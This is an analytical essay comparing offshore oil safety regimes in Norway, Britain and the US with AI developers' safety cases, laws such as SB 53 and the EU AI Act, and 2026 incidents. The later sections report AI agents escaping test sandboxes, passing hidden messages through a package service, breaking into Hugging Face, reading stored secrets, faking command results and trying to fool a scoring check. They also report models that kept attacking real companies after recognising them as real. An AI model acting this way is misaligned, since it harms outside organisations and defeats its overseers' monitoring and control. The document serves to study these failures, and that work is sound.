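In Norway, near misses peaked at 120 in 2002, fell for about a decade, and have been roughly level since 2013. But *Qualitative study* (Dick, Pollard and colleagues, 2023), a report for the regulator, found no systematic improvement in the number of well control incidents between 2005 and 2021. Norway's regulation was goal-based throughout these years, so the choice of goals over fixed rules can't by itself explain why near misses fell or why they stopped falling.

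The survey may also be slow to show a growing danger. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed platforms nearly doubled in 2025, while the number of near misses stayed the same. Companies also supply much of the data. Havtil checks the incidents against its own databases, but the Auditor General found that some companies had wrongly told the regulator they had corrected breaches.

Comparing these numbers with another country's is risky. Holand (2017), in *Loss of Well Control Occurrence and Size Estimators, Phase I and II*, counted 26 losses of well control in British and Norwegian waters together over 16 years. Havtil includes much milder events, so it counted 15 well control incidents in Norway in 2025 alone. Vinnem compared gas leaks across countries, adjusted for production and hours worked, and found the lowest levels in Norway and Britain. That favours the two goal-based regimes,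 but he did not know each country's minimum size for reporting a leak.

### Differences besides regulation

Working conditions differ between the Gulf of Mexico and the North Sea. Oil & Gas Journal notes that American installations are smaller and more numerous, that workers transfer between them many times more often, and that boat traffic is heavier. Each transfer carries a risk of injury under either kind of regulation. The companies also differ. According to the National Academies' *Modernizing the U.S. Offshore Oil and Gas Inspection Program for Increased Agility* (2021), contractors did more than 86 per cent of American offshore work between 2008 and 2019. This matters because some data sets leave contractors out.

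Norway's strong unions are another possible cause of its low death rate. A few weeks before the blowout, Transocean surveyed its crews, including the one on the Deepwater Horizon. *Changing Business as Usual* reports that 46 per cent of those surveyed thought some workers feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A crew without that fear would probably be safer under either kind of regulation.

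Even deaths are harder to count than they seem. According to Bud's Offshore Energy's *International Offshore Safety Performance Data* (2010), most data sets had at least one serious fault, such as voluntary reporting, no verification or inconsistent definitions. The same blog found that the US regulator had left six deaths from "natural causes" at offshore facilities out of its 2022 count. Including them would have doubled the year's total to 12.

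Injury rates are an unreliable substitute for major accident rates. Injuries are far more common, but a company can reduce falls and cut fingers without making an explosion any less likely. BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. During that decade, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people, and investigators found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety instead of control of major hazards. The National Academies also warn that injury trends do not indicate the risk of a disaster.

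Counts of well incidents have a similar weakness. In the American figures that the National Academies reproduce, the 2010 financial year had two losses of well control, fewer than in any of the next five years, even though one of the two was Macondo.

### How little a clean record proves

A long clean record can hide a serious danger, as the Nimrod's did. To see how much danger, suppose every installation has the same probability p of a major accident each year. The chance of seeing none in n installation-years (one installation operating for one year is one installation-year) is

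(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e⁻ᵖⁿ

This falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. With no accidents, the 95 per cent upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, after 1,000 installation-years without a major accident, the true rate could still be 0.3 per cent per installation per year. A country with 100 installations would build up that record in ten years, but at that rate it would still have a major accident about every three years on average.

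Havtil counts no major accident on a Norwegian installation since 1990. If the sector's overall risk stayed constant over that period, 35 years without a major accident would still be consistent with a rate as high as about one every 12 years. Vinnem, however, classifies the Snorre A blowout as a major accident, although it killed nobody. Counting it raises the upper bound to about one every seven years.

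Before Macondo, American regulators could also have claimed a good record. The National Academies' list of major offshore disasters has none in US waters in the 21 years between a 1989 accident that killed seven people on a Gulf platform and Macondo.

A clean record carries some information if it covers enough wells. Bercha found no loss of control during drilling in 1,143 Dutch wells, which puts the upper bound on the rate at about 2.6 per 1,000 wells, a little below the rates for the North Sea and the US Gulf. Dutch drilling may have been safer, but this was the best result among the five regions Bercha compared. In production, a single event made the Dutch rate the highest of the five.

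Telling two regimes apart takes even more data. Two countries might have 100 installations each, with one averaging a major accident every 1,000 installation-years and the other every 2,000. Over 30 years, we would expect three accidents in the first and 1.5 in the second. About a third of the time, the more dangerous country would have as few accidents as the safer one, or fewer. Technology and regulation would also have changed in that time.

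### Did the reforms cause the improvement?

Vinnem writes that Norway's strict framework "appears to pay off in terms of low risk levels". His evidence is that Norway and Britain improved a great deal and now have low rates. He does not separate the effect of regulation from that of better equipment, helicopters or training. He also describes Norway as the only country that adds minimum prescriptive requirements to its goals, so if Norway's regulation did reduce risk, the fixed rules may be part of the reason.

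Bennear (2015), in *Offshore Oil and Gas Drilling*, found that the American, British and Norwegian regimes were converging on a similar mix of strict liability, direct commands and required management systems. Recent comparisons between them are therefore less informative about the effects of goals and fixed rules. Bennear also found that accidents in a country's own waters largely determined when it adopted each part of the mix. This complicates any comparison of the years before and after a reform. Britain introduced safety cases after 167 people died on Piper Alpha, and the following years would almost certainly have been less deadly even if it had changed nothing.

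A study could try to isolate the reform's effect by comparing the change in Britain after 1992 with the change over the same years in a country that kept its old rules. New technology would affect both countries, so a larger improvement in Britain would be some evidence for the reform. The study would probably have to count leaks or kicks, because disasters are too rare. But reforms often change what companies must report. When the American regulator revised its reporting rules in July 2006, it warned that the change might affect that year's count of lost wells.

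### Why investigations are better evidence here

Norway and Britain, the two main goal-based regimes, have few deaths and few large gas leaks by international standards. This is decent evidence against Leveson's suggestion that goal-based offshore regimes have had much higher accident rates, but much weaker evidence that goal-based regulation caused the low numbers.

Even perfect accident counts would reveal little about hazards that the operator did not expect. If a well never blows out, its planners may have found every danger, or they may have missed one that never came into play. Whether an incident becomes a disaster also depends on luck. Holand studied 117 losses of well control that occurred in the US Gulf and other closely regulated waters between 2000 and 2015, and only about 8.5 per cent ignited. Snorre A did not ignite, so it adds nothing to a count of deaths.

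An investigator can find out what the planners knew, which check should have stopped them and why it didn't. Dick and colleagues drew on incident reports and interviews as well as statistics, and named four challenges for the industry: competence in well control, learning from experience, risk management and management of change. They would not have found any of these from a yearly total of well incidents.

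Accident investigations can show that a risk review missed a hazard, but not how many other reviews found one, because nobody investigates a well that an engineer redesigned before an accident. Regulators could ask companies to record every plan that a review changed or stopped. The companies would produce these records themselves, but an inspector could compare them with earlier drafts of the plans.

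## How AI developers write safety cases today

Offshore investigators could compare what an operator had written with what happened on the rig. AI developers have only recently begun to write safety arguments detailed enough for such a comparison. Researchers proposed several forms for these arguments in 2024. By late 2026, OpenAI was introducing written safety arguments for its largest training runs, and governments had begun to require related documents.

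### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four kinds of argument that a developer could use, each of which can fail in its own way:

| Argument | Claim | How a hazard could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The model could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions | Testers overlook a way of causing harm, or fail to bring out an ability |
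| Control | The model could not cause a catastrophe under the restrictions in place | The model or a user finds a weakness that testers did not try |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause a catastrophe but reliably behaves as intended | Real use differs from the tests, or a rare input causes dangerous behaviour |
| Deference | A credible AI adviser judges the model safe | The adviser is mistaken or dishonest |

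"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" (Clymer et al., 2024) predicts that developers will need different arguments as models improve. For a weak model, a developer can argue that it isn't capable of causing a catastrophe. For a stronger one, the developer has to show that restrictions will prevent a catastrophe, and eventually that the model will behave well even where it could do harm. If the systems become too complex for people to judge, the only argument left may be that credible AI advisors consider them safe.

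The paper rates sixteen specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how strong they could be, and how well they would work for very powerful models. None gets the top rating on all three. Tests of dangerous abilities rate well on the first two but badly on the third, because a model that could automate half of all intellectual work would probably have some of those abilities.

The developer first describes the system and where it will operate, whichever argument it chooses. It then replaces the broad claim that there will be no catastrophe with a list of specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) leaving the company's servers. In the rest of the case, the developer argues that these outcomes are unlikely, first for each part of the system alone and then for the parts acting together.

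An outcome missing from that list gets no further attention, however careful the later work is. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1 per cent as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe over the period of use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer lists ten outcomes and correctly estimates each at 0.005 per cent. The risk is then at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₀ + p(unlisted) = 0.05% + p(unlisted)

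The model passes comfortably if unlisted outcomes add no risk. But if the developer has overlooked an outcome with a 1 per cent chance, the true risk is at least ten times the limit, even though every calculation in the document is correct.

To deal with such gaps, Clymer and colleagues proposed that outside experts write a "risk case" against the model, and that the regulator decide after reading both the risk case and the safety case, as a court hears both sides. They suggested that regulators pay for this work so that at least as much expert effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. Unlike Haddon-Cave's risk cases, which would have replaced safety cases, these would accompany them.

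### From a claim about cyberattacks to a test score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for one danger, cyberattacks. They used Claims Arguments Evidence, a notation that breaks a claim into more specific ones until evidence can support each directly. Simplified, and with illustrative examples, the argument runs as follows:

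1. The top claim is that the model does not have abilities that pose an unacceptable cyber risk.
2. The developer supports it with risk models, which describe how the abilities could lead to harm. One might be that the model helps an unskilled person carry out an attack that would normally need an expert.
3. For each risk model, the developer designs proxy tasks, which are safe substitutes for the real attack. The tasks should be such that a model that fails them could not carry out the attack either.
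4. The developer tests the model on these tasks after trying hard to bring out its best performance.
5. The scores, and the records of how the developer obtained them, are the evidence.

Developers are most likely to miss a hazard at the second step. If nobody thinks of a risk model, nobody designs a task for it, and the evidence at the bottom of the diagram still looks complete. Developers can also miss a hazard between the second and third steps, because the proxy tasks may test one method of attack while the model is capable of another.

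The fourth step can underestimate a model, which may score badly because the testers gave it poor instructions or because it is deliberately hiding what it can do. Clymer and colleagues recommend training the model on examples of people completing the tasks, then retesting it. They concede that this can miss an ability if the model would succeed by a method the examples don't contain. Even an accurate score can go out of date after release, when users connect the model to better tools. So they want developers to show a margin of safety by testing the model on easier versions of the dangerous task, since a model that fails those is probably some way from managing the task itself.

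A safety case can also miss a hazard because its scope is too narrow. A template for release decisions does not cover what a model does during internal testing, which is where the incidents that led to OpenAI's 2026 guidelines began.

Clymer and colleagues accept that the red team, the people who look for ways to cause harm, "will inevitably miss threat vectors". The developer therefore has to argue that its red team is about as good at finding threat vectors as the people and models it is worried about, which is hard for a reviewer to check.

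One way to get a rough idea of the gap is to borrow a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose that two teams search separately, one finds 20 hazards and the other 15, and 10 appear on both lists. If the searches are independent, the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30

The teams have found 25 hazards between them, so about five are probably missing. But two teams with similar training tend to find and overlook the same hazards, so the true number missing is probably higher.

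Some safety objectives are also far too strict for tests alone to support. In an illustrative case, Buhl and colleagues set the limit at a one in ten million chance per year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. By the rule of three, showing this from operating history alone would take about 30 million years without such an event. A claim to meet the limit therefore has to rest on the argument that connects the tests to the world, which depends on the list of risk models.

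### When a model is too capable for the first argument

By 2026, the inability argument was becoming hard to make for cyberattacks. In August, OpenAI disclosed that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest category of cyber ability in its safety policy, according to a Japanese news report (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内*, 2026).

That policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, requires the company to have sufficient safeguards before it releases a model with "High" abilities. For a "Critical" model, it requires them during development too, even if no release is planned, so OpenAI can't wait until the model is finished to make its safety argument. In the same month, OpenAI acknowledged that the framework was outdated and said it was rewriting it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

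### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

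*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes what the documentation must cover. The team must explain how it reduces the chance that training teaches the model bad behaviour, how it isolates the model, and how it monitors the model during the run. To reduce the chance of teaching bad behaviour, people and AI agents check the training tasks for flaws that would let a model earn rewards by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and changes its behaviour in response.

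The review then has several steps:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk.
2. The training team has to respond to it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run.
4. Internal overseers, such as the board's safety committee, can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check whether it is true.

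The dissent report is the part the Snorre A team most needed. Statoil's managers approved the drilling programme before its planned review, whereas at OpenAI the criticism and the reply come before the leaders decide. Unlike the outside experts Clymer and colleagues had in mind, the dissenter works for the company and may have to work with the training team again the next month.

The three executives' vetoes give less protection than three independent checks would, because all three executives read the same safety case and will probably all miss a hazard that is absent from both the case and the dissent report. They also share an interest in finishing the model. OpenAI tries to offset that interest by making the senior leader of a run directly responsible for its safety case and by counting safety in performance reviews.

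Another safeguard pauses the run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, so it does not depend on anyone's willingness to stop. But someone can acknowledge an alert without understanding it, much as workers at Macondo misread a pressure test. According to 卜, the monitoring also has to catch known types of misbehaviour, so a new type may not set off an alert.

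OpenAI's plan also requires the company to be ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw. This requirement is stricter than the Norwegian rule on consents, but it too depends on someone noticing the problem and seeing why it matters.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* had criticised AI safety cases for starting too late, and the guidelines partly address that criticism. But they begin with reinforcement learning, which usually follows a long first stage of training on text. By then the developer has already chosen the model's basic design, including how easily people can read its reasoning.

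In September, OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice and expected them to change within weeks. The guidelines describe what the company thinks it should do, and no public record yet shows how often a dissent report has changed or stopped a run.

### Reviews before wider use

On 18 November OpenAI described what happens after training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into three stages, and the company reviews both the model and its safeguards before moving it to the next one. 日本時事新聞 summarises the stages:

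| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in an isolated environment | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | Employees use it for real work outside isolation | The model's training to behave as intended, filters and monitoring |
| Public use | Individuals and organisations use it | The model's training, filters and investigation of misuse afterwards |

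OpenAI's safety argument changes as a model moves from research to use by employees. In research, OpenAI says it cannot yet rely on a model's good behaviour alone, so it makes what Clymer and colleagues would call a control argument. A central system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researchers' own programs include no way to stop it. Once employees start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code, and the argument depends more on the model's trustworthiness.

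OpenAI treats that first move as a large increase in risk and tests the model beforehand. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions. In others, the company replays its employees' past coding sessions with the new model in place and looks at how it tends to behave. The replays are better for finding hazards nobody has listed, because the testers don't have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. However, they show only what the model does in situations similar to those past sessions.

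Before public release, OpenAI runs more safety tests and publishes the results, and for its most capable models it brings in outside testers. It also reviews the alerts from internal use. This review serves a similar purpose to the barrier tests at the handover of a Norwegian well, because the people who approve the release may not have seen how the model behaved inside the company.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

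The other two leading American developers also use written safety arguments, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* counts safety cases among the elements of both companies' frameworks. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work or its users, which concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but disputed some of the supporting arguments. Because this disagreement was published, outsiders can see which steps a competent critic found weak, which is seldom possible before an accident under Norwegian internal control.

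In February 2026, Anthropic updated its safety policy and committed to publishing such documents regularly, as risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. Their name and content are close to what Greenblatt had asked for.

Google DeepMind's framework, as revised in September 2025, requires a safety case when a model reaches a level that the company regards as critical in a listed ability, such as carrying out cyberattacks. The company must write the safety case before general release, and an internal governance body must find it adequate. This resembles acceptance under British offshore regulation, except that the company, rather than a regulator, accepts the safety case. A model that is dangerous in an unlisted way would not trigger the requirement.

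METR introduced the idea of frontier AI safety policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve. In three of the policies it compared, developers said only that they intended to explore oversight by boards or outsiders.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports a review panel's grades for whole companies. The panel gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. It also criticised Anthropic's military work, so a grade depends on much more than how well a company argues that a particular model is safe. A poor grade may embarrass a company, but the panel can't delay a release.

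### Who has said no

There is some evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can stop a model. Under the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees them. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that it had twice formally requested a delay of models, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring. The company also dropped the release of a new model in late September 2026, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026).

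These decisions count in OpenAI's favour. Nobody inside Statoil refused the Snorre A planners. Without the safety documents, though, outsiders can't tell whether someone found the problem through the written argument or in another way.

A dispute in October raised doubts about how freely employees could object. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's overseers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and to work with outside experts. They urged OpenAI to keep the promise its chief executive, Altman, made in September to give independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information and denied firing them for speaking out, according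 to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026).

Whoever is right about the dismissals, a dissent report is useful only if its writer is willing to dissent. Consultants on Snorre A were slower to criticise because they hoped for new contracts. An evaluator who works inside the company but is employed elsewhere would have less to fear, provided the company can't easily end the arrangement.

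### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026, as TensorFeed notes. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

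Developers don't need the state government to accept any of these documents before a release. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, including a developer's failure to follow its own framework. British oil companies have a similar duty to follow their own safety cases. A $1 million penalty is small for companies of this size, and about a tenth of Statoil's fine for Snorre A.

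SB 53 also protects employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger, and it requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These provisions could reveal a hazard that the framework omits, though incident reports would do so only after an incident has happened.

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 in response to both SB 53 and the European rules. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. For each model, OpenAI documents why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would invalidate that judgement, which together make up much of what a safety case needs.

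As a precaution, OpenAI may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out. It also regards a single test of an ability as a lower bound on what users might achieve. But it describes its approach to manipulation and most of its levels for loss of control as exploratory. A reviewer can therefore hold the company to fairly definite thresholds for cyberattacks but not for a model that evades its developer's control.

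New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, largely follows California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer won't need the office's approval to release a model.

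### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. It leaves the method largely open, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign must show that it meets the Act by other adequate means. Norway's offshore safety guidelines work in much the same way.

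A provider that follows the code writes a general framework and then a report on each model, which it normally sends to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model, including why the provider considers the risks acceptable and what would make that justification fail. Providers must use independent evaluators unless they qualify for an exception. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI has committed to considering at least every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, and to revising them if further training or new connections to other software increase the risk.

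The code lists the same four dangers as OpenAI's framework. It also directs providers to look for others and to include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This is the most direct attempt in any of these laws to deal with unlisted hazards. How well it works will depend on how hard companies search and whether the AI Office can recognise a poor search.

A provider does not need the AI Office to accept the report before releasing a model. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mistral, which is based in the EU, came last in the Future of Life Institute's index a month before those powers began. That ranking is a reason not to assume that written duties alone produce good safety work, but it came too early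 to show the effect of enforcement.

### Between Norway and Britain

None of these laws is an exact copy of either offshore model:

| Regime | Who writes the document | Who reads it | Must anyone accept it first? | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian internal control | The operator | The regulator, mainly in samples | No, though some activities need a consent | Orders, fines, shutdown |
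| California's SB 53 | The developer | The public, with some summaries for a state office | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | The developer | The public and a state office | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and its code | The provider | The AI Office | No | Up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million; restriction or withdrawal |
| British offshore safety case | The operator | The regulator | Yes | Prosecution; suspension of the case, which shuts the installation |

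California's SB 53 is closest to Norwegian internal control, since the company writes its own system and the state holds the company responsible for following it. But SB 53 provides for no audits, site visits or consents, so it lacks most of the regulator's role in the Norwegian system. Its main addition is public disclosure, which lets researchers and journalists look for gaps in a framework, though they see only what the company publishes.

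The European system is closer to Britain's than to Norway's. A provider has to put its justification for a particular model into one report and send it to an authority that can challenge it, which Norway does not require of oil companies. But a British platform can't start operating until HSE accepts its safety case, whereas a European provider can release its model and keep it on the market while the authority is still reading the report, unless the Commission intervenes.

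OpenAI's own reviews are stricter than any of these laws on one point, because a single senior reviewer can stop a training run from continuing. But OpenAI wrote the September guidelines itself and can change them. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI wants Congress to make national safety requirements mandatory and supports state legislation in the meantime, including California bills on independent assessment.

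## AI models that left their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI hosting company. By September, Anthropic, Meta and Google had disclosed that their models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Nobody was hurt, so the closest offshore comparison is a near miss. OpenAI published its safety case guidelines only afterwards, so the incidents are evidence about the checks developers relied on before then.

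### What OpenAI believed about its test

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software weaknesses. It switched off the safeguards it puts on public models because they would have hidden what the models could do. Many copies of the models, called agents, worked in parallel. Each agent had its own sandbox, a virtual computer that OpenAI meant to isolate it from the internet and the other agents.

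With the usual safeguards off, this isolation was the main barrier. But agents often need to install software, so OpenAI let the sandboxes use an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says it balanced security against usefulness, based on its understanding of the threat at the time. It did not expect agents to use the service as a message board and a way out of the sandboxes.

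The technical report and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describe how that happened:

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training left each other notes in the package service and reached the internet | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
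| 4–7 July | Agent activity brought down the package service | It closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and got back onto the internet | It did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | It did not notice |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
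| 19–21 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the test, informed Hugging Face and disclosed its role |

OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face had contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised its agents were responsible.

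On 5 July, OpenAI staff discovered that agents had taken control of the package service, which gave the company a good chance to prevent the break-in. But the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered, although one team had seen it in May and responders had traced it in June. They treated the takeover as a security fault in one service and repaired that fault. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

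### Why the agents did it

OpenAI identified four patterns in the agents' behaviour: cheating to get a high score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Training may have contributed to the behaviour, because during one run that helped produce the main model involved, agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks, and some earned rewards for it.

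The break-in did not raise the agents' scores. They already had a way to produce the answers, but they had concluded from published material that the scoring program would also check how the answers were produced. They spent much of their effort learning how to fool that check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

OpenAI's public products already used an automatic review system that would probably have helped. When the company later ran it on some of the agents' records, the system flagged many dangerous actions. Before July, OpenAI had mainly monitored internal use of frontier models and its largest training runs. It did not monitor every task in which a model used tools, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

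### METR's six days at OpenAI

OpenAI also invited two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, the critic of AI safety cases, to investigate, and they spent six days in OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked the results of some commands, though the fakes METR found were small experiments. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents seldom seemed motivated to deceive people and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program.

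OpenAI was generous with access in some respects. It extended the visit from two days to six and supplied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The extra time let METR correct its initial belief that "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It learned only on its third visit that this was the name of an agent, usually one that organised much of the work. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 of free use of OpenAI's models, which it needed because the transcripts were too long for three people to read.

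However, OpenAI set the dates, agreed the questions in advance and could redact any non-public information. Nearly everything METR reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The review did not cover the earlier incidents in training, the effectiveness of the safeguards or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. METR could therefore explain what the agents did, but not why the company had missed the signs in May and June. Similarly, an inquiry into Snorre A that covered only the last week before the blowout would have missed the change to the plan and the cancelled review.

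METR also acknowledged that it depends on good relations with developers and that a damaging report might discourage them from inviting outsiders in future. It said this had influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stood by its conclusions.

For the earlier months, the public depends mainly on OpenAI's own 37-page report. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that this report does not include the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave the agents. Unclear limits in those instructions could help explain why agents went outside their tasks. METR's agreed questions did cover the instructions.

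### Two pauses and an earlier warning

Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks after the incident and had kept its largest planned reinforcement learning runs on hold after that. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, and the process now stops if staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. According to eWeek, OpenAI estimated that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the work it covers.

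The new controls were not fully effective. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In June, its on-call staff had let a test continue after seeing agents misuse the network, so the second pause suggests that OpenAI had become more willing to stop work.

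At the end of September, the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the July incident to warn that the company was not adequately monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to the story, which The Straits Times carried as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). OpenAI says it is committed to safety and acts promptly on reported problems.

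Emails written before an incident are better evidence than memories collected after it. These emails don't show that the two employees foresaw agents working together, and executives at a large company presumably receive many warnings that come to nothing. But OpenAI's own investigation later confirmed that poor monitoring of tests was one of the weaknesses.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After reading OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began to review 141,006 of its own test runs on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the instructions in each test told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the connection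 open without either company knowing. Anthropic acknowledged that checking the connections carefully beforehand, or monitoring the tests live, would have helped reveal the problem.

In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of data. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its target, and continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public software library, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An internal research model broke into a company's application but stopped once it concluded that the company was real. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the incidents.

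The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic found the incident in August while gathering records for METR, then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

In July Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their training to behave as intended. It revised that view in September and now thinks that Mythos 5 explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran the model from points midway through the incident with clearer evidence, it usually kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model had decided to stop during its own incident, but it carried on in most of the reruns, which made that decision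 less reassuring. Anthropic conceded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The July explanation was also more comfortable, because closing a connection is much easier than changing how a model behaves.

Anthropic had been working on security for months, and in the spring it moved about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy. But it overlooked its test environments, especially those run by outside partners. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company now asks partners to check before every test that the environment is isolated, monitor each run live, and confirm that the task has a solution.

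Verifying the isolation would not have prevented a related incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, because its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. This was their standard practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI itself reported the incident and has changed the practice.

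Axios notes that Meta has said one of its models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports a similar case at Google.

### How unexpected were these hazards?

As on Snorre A, somebody already knew about most of the hazards that the plans left out.

| Hazard missing from the plan | Who knew about it | Kind of unanticipated hazard |
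|---|---|---|
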